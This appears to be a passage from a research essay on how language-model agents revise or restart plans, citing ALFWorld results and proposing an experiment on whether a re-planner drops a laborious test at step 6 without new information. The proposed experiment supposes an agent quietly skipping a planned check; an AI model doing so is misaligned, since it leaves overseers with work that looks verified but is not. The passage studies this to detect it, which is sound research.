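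Starting again can work better than revising. In another of Oota and colleagues' designs, the planner wrote up to four alternative plans, the executor tried each from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picked the best run. DeepSeek-V4 solved 91.8% of the ALFWorld tasks this way and Qwen 79.6%, but Gemma solved only 49.5%, less than with revision. This design uses a larger budget, but a fresh start also removes the record of earlier mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that such a record could cause new mistakes. Starting again isn't an option when an action is irreversible, such as paying for a flight.

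### Revision without news

Strotz's selves, unlike an economic planner with stable preferences, would revise a plan without new information. None of these comparisons isolates such revisions. In AdaPlanBench, every revision followed feedback on the previous plan, and the re-planners in the studies by Aghzal and colleagues and by Oota and colleagues saw the results of new steps. The closest evidence is the repeated violations in AdaPlanBench, but those show a re-planner failing to use information it already had rather than revising a plan without new information.

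A researcher could check for this using saved runs in which a laborious test is due at step 6 and the first five steps go exactly as planned. The re-planner would write the remaining plan after step 1 in some runs and after step 5 in others. It should keep the test equally often at both points if its preferences are stable, but drop it more often after step 5 if it behaves like Strotz's selves. Detecting a rise in the drop rate from 10% to 25% would take about 100 independent runs at each point, at the usual significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect.

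The re-planner might also drop the test because it has lost track of the plan in the longer context after step 5. To check, the researcher could replace the laborious test with an equally useful quick one in half of the runs. A re-planner that had lost track of the plan would drop both tests about equally often, while a re-planner that behaved like Strotz's selves would mostly drop the laborious test. The researcher should also tell the re-planner at the start how many steps it has, because finding out at step 5 that the budget is nearly gone would be new information.
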